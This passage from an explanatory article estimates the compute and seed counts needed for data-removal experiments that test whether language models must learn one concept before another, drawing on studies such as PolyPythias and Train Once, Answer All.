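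| Remove every pair, with controls, five seeds | 1,050 | 22,000 | 31 million |
| Remove every combination, one seed, no controls | 32,768 | 680,000 | 960 million |

The rule underestimates the time for small models. If the Wikipedia sentences average 25 tokens, one of Dai and colleagues' runs processed about 2.4 billion tokens and should have taken about 40 minutes at the assumed speed. It took 30 times as long, probably because a batch of 32 sentences is too small to use an H100's full capacity. Moderately larger models may therefore take less time than one would expect from the small ones. A run with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens would take 83 hours at the assumed speed, only four times as long as the runs with 67 million parameters. The 150 runs would take 12,500 GPU-hours.

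Some published experiments have used far more computing time than that. *How to inject knowledge efficiently?* (2025) studied how often a model must see a piece of knowledge to memorise it. The researchers filtered out text that mentioned the relevant entities, then added the knowledge back in measured amounts. Training all the models took over 2,000 hours on 128 A100s, an older type of GPU, for a total of more than 256,000 GPU-hours. The same design could show how much of A's data a model needs before it learns B. That is more informative than comparing all of A's data with none, but each amount tested needs its own training run.

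*Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes removal experiments that used much more text per model, with 500 billion tokens of general text followed by 50 billion of more specialised text. The aim was to keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of the models. The stronger of two filters removed 8.42% of the documents from the first stage and 9.36% from the second. By the rule of thumb, training a 7-billion-parameter model on this many tokens would take about 16,000 GPU-hours.

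To reduce the cost of the filtering runs, the researchers trained their models only until they could score 50% on a test of the relevant biology. Experiments on prerequisites could save money in the same way, by ending every run soon after the full-data model has learned both A and B. However, these shorter runs would not show whether a concept is a strict prerequisite or whether its absence only causes a long delay.

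### Why one run is not enough

Two runs on the same data can differ by as much as many of the effects researchers hope to find. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) measured this variation by retraining five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds each, which made ten runs per size including the originals. The seeds changed both the initial parameter values and the composition of the batches.

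Models trained with different seeds mostly had similar average accuracy, but they often answered the same question differently. Their agreement was about 0.5 for most of training, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two models each chose among four options equally often, a score of 0.5 would mean they gave the same answer to about 63% of the questions. An experiment with few test items can therefore find differences between models that are equally good overall.

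In two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters, the loss spiked during training and the final accuracy was unusually low. If this happened in a run without A's data, it could look as though B depended on A. If two runs in ten fail this way on average, a comparison between one removal run and one control has a 36% chance of including at least one failed run.

Timing also varies between runs. Van der Wal and colleagues divided each run into five phases using statistics of the weights, a method that Elgaar and Amiri later applied to curricula. In models with 160 million parameters, the second change of phase came at step 18,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 800 steps. In models with 410 million parameters, it came at step 35,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 24,000 steps, even after excluding the two bad runs. This variation suggests that a delay of a few thousand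 steps in a single run means little, although the phase changes don't mark when concepts emerge.

The number of runs needed to detect an effect depends on this spread. If the effect is *d* points and the standard deviation between seeds is *s* points, about 16*s*²/*d*² runs in each condition give an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The standard deviation among Dai and colleagues' five full-data models ranged from 0.4 to 8.7 points across the 15 phenomena, with a median of 2.4. At the median, detecting an effect of 2 points takes about 23 runs with A's data and 23 without. For phrases like "at least", where the standard deviation was 4.8, it takes about 92 of each. These figures may be too low, because the five models saw the sentences in the same order and differed only in their initial values.

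Starting both runs of a comparison from the same initial values can reduce the number of runs needed. If the paired scores have a correlation of .8, about 5 pairs are enough at the median spread, although the formula underestimates the number needed when there are so few runs. It is less clear how similar paired runs are, because Dai and colleagues found the 4.7-point change after removing random sentences even though their runs had the same initial values.

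If none of the 210 ordered pairs had any dependence, about 10 would still pass a 5% significance test by chance. Dividing the threshold by 210 corrects for this, but raises the number of runs needed per condition from 23 to about 59. With only five pairs of runs, the exact test that Dai and colleagues used cannot give a *p*-value below 1/32, or about 3%, however large the effect. Five seeds are enough to find drops of 10 or 20 points in a few chosen phenomena, but too few to map all the small links among 15.

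### Small models as stand-ins

Because large models are expensive to train, researchers usually change the training data of small models and hope that large ones would respond in the same way. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested this with ten training sets. Six each came from a single source, such as Wikipedia, and the other four were chosen by automatic data selection methods. They trained models of 40 million to 760 million parameters on each set, then measured the loss on six test sets.

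The number of training tokens increased in proportion to the number of parameters, so the computation rose with the square of the model's size. The largest model had about 13 times as many parameters as the 57-million-parameter model and took 175 times as much computation. The two models' losses were generally highly correlated, so a training set that was good for the small model tended to be good for the large one. A model with 40 million parameters took 370 times less computation than the largest. Its losses still correlated highly with the largest model's on four test sets, but poorly on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both consist of questions with factual answers.

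The losses could correspond even when the small model's accuracy was no better than guessing. Researchers studying prerequisites may therefore be able to use a small model that never passes B's test to find which data brings it closer to passing. They would have to compare losses or margins, because accuracy would stay near chance with or without A's data.

But effects can be much smaller in a large model even when the correlation is high. Suppose three removals raise a small model's loss by 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and a large model's loss by 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The correlation is perfect, but the large model is barely affected. Small models may therefore be useful for ranking removals but unreliable for predicting whether the large model would fail to learn B. The ten training sets also differed much more than two copies of a corpus that differ by a few per cent of their sentences. Wikipedia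 could be better than another source for a given test in both small and large models, even if removing one construction affected those models differently.

Khaddaj and colleagues also used small models for attribution. They chose training text for the largest model using influence scores from models of several sizes, and the chosen text always worked better than random text. The benefit began to shrink once the scoring model's computation fell to a quarter of the large model's. This range is much narrower than the factor of 175, which suggests that choosing individual pieces of text requires a closer match between models than comparing whole training sets does. In image classification, scores from networks 1,000 times smaller predicted the large network's results almost as well as its own scores did (0.19 compared with 0.21, where 1 is perfect), though neither set of predictions was very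 accurate.

Small and large models also seem to acquire linguistic information on a similar schedule. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how well simple classifiers could read properties such as parts of speech from the internal states of the Pythia models. The curves for different model sizes had an average correlation of .99, partly because the researchers combined seven tasks and all the checkpoints. Any two curves that start low, rise over the same period and level off will correlate highly, even if particular concepts emerge in a different order.

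### Starting from a saved checkpoint

Researchers can save money by starting several runs from one checkpoint instead of training each from scratch. The runs have to branch before the model learns A, so the saving is larger when it learns A late. If the model learns A at step 10,000 of 100,000, branching at step 8,000 saves only 8% of each run, but if it learns A at step 80,000, branching at step 70,000 saves 70%.

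Each branch keeps whatever the model learned before that point, including any parts of A that the test for A doesn't measure. The branches also share a seed, so if the original run learned B in an unusual way, every branch will too. Researchers therefore still need checkpoints from several runs. Van der Wal and colleagues provide 154 checkpoints from each of the 50 Pythia runs, along with each run's training text in order. Researchers can use these to start removal experiments from ten seeds without repeating the early training.

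Removing data for only part of training also reduces the compute needed. Chen and colleagues removed data only while attention heads were forming, starting either from scratch or from published checkpoints. For the smallest Pythia model, this period was 1,000 of 143,000 training steps. Such short runs make it possible to test many removals, but only for their effect on timing. Even so, they judged that retraining models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters would take too much compute, so for those they only looked at which samples had high influence.

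Using influence scores alone takes even less compute, a few per cent of what retraining needs, but the scores can only be used to pick candidate sentences for removal.

### Several experiments in one run

A single training run can also contain several experiments. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten at once while training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, and repeated them in models of three other sizes, up to 2.7 billion parameters. In one experiment, they inserted texts about fictional entities and later asked the model about those entities, and in another they added made-up school mathematics problems. Together, the ten experiments changed 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the data.

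Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies that had used separate runs, and all five gave results consistent with the originals. The experiments hardly affected the model's performance on 10,000 unrelated benchmark questions. It scored 55.15%, compared with 55.51% for a model trained without them.

This only works if no experiment affects the results of another. Before the main run, Bordt and Pawelczyk checked for such interactions by briefly training a checkpoint on text that included data from one experiment at a time, at about 1% of the total, and then measuring the results of all ten experiments. They found no significant interactions, though the check was unsuitable for one experiment on memorisation. The same procedure did detect links between ordinary benchmarks. Training on the answers to an easy set of science questions raised accuracy on a harder set by 6.2 points.

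Researchers who study prerequisites are trying to measure these interactions. If a researcher removes the data for A and C in the same run and the model fails to learn B, either removal could be the cause. Bordt and Pawelczyk warn against combining experiments that target similar behaviour or change a large part of the data, and removing several grammatical constructions from one corpus would do both.

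Their check resembles the table that Dai and colleagues produced by retraining, because it measures how training on each kind of data changes the results for every other kind. It takes less compute, since it needs only a short run per concept. Like the skills graph, it could miss a dependence on anything the model had already learned.

Shared runs would work better for testing dependence between invented concepts. Researchers could write texts for 200 pairs of fictional facts or rules, A and B, where B might build on A. They would include B's text for every pair and A's text for a random half, so one run would provide 100 cases of B with A and 100 without. Because the concepts are invented, the model could not learn A from anything else in the corpus, and this would also avoid the leaks that affect filters for grammar. However, results for invented material might not hold for something as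 widespread as subject-verb agreement.

### Effects that change with scale

All these ways of reducing the cost except shared runs make it easier to use small models or short runs, but some evidence suggests that the effects often differ in larger models. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiments, changes to the data were often detectable in small models but generally had more effect in larger ones. The mathematics problems, which made up 0.09% of the training data, clearly improved the model with 1.5 billion parameters, but the ability to solve them appeared only in models with at least 546 million. Testing only the model with 179 million parameters would have missed this benefit.

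Effects can also disappear as models get bigger. For example, sorted training data no longer helped with wh-questions at 410 million parameters. A result from a small model is therefore more convincing if the effect remains in larger models, even over a modest range of sizes.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) studied pretraining with a lot of computation but little data, and found that sufficiently trained large models benefited from some of the web text that developers usually filter out as poor. This is only indirect evidence about prerequisites, because the filters select by quality and not by concept. But it suggests that large models can learn from text that small ones can't use. If so, a large model may have more ways to learn A from the sentences that a filter leaves in the data, and a concept that is a strict prerequisite in a small model may only make learning easier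 in a large one.

The influential text may also change with model size. Dai and colleagues note that earlier research on influence functions found that the influential examples for larger models share fewer words with the text being tested. A list of influential sentences for a model with 67 million parameters may therefore be wrong for one with 7 billion, even if both models depend on the same concepts.

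Researchers with a limited budget could use small models to find the strongest links and then retest those links at several model sizes. Retesting three links in models with 1 billion parameters, with a removal run and a control run for each link and ten seeds for each run, would take 60 runs, or about 5,000 GPU-hours at the assumed speed. At 7 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, a single removal run and its control would take about 58,000 GPU-hours, ten times as many as Dai and colleagues used to train all their models.
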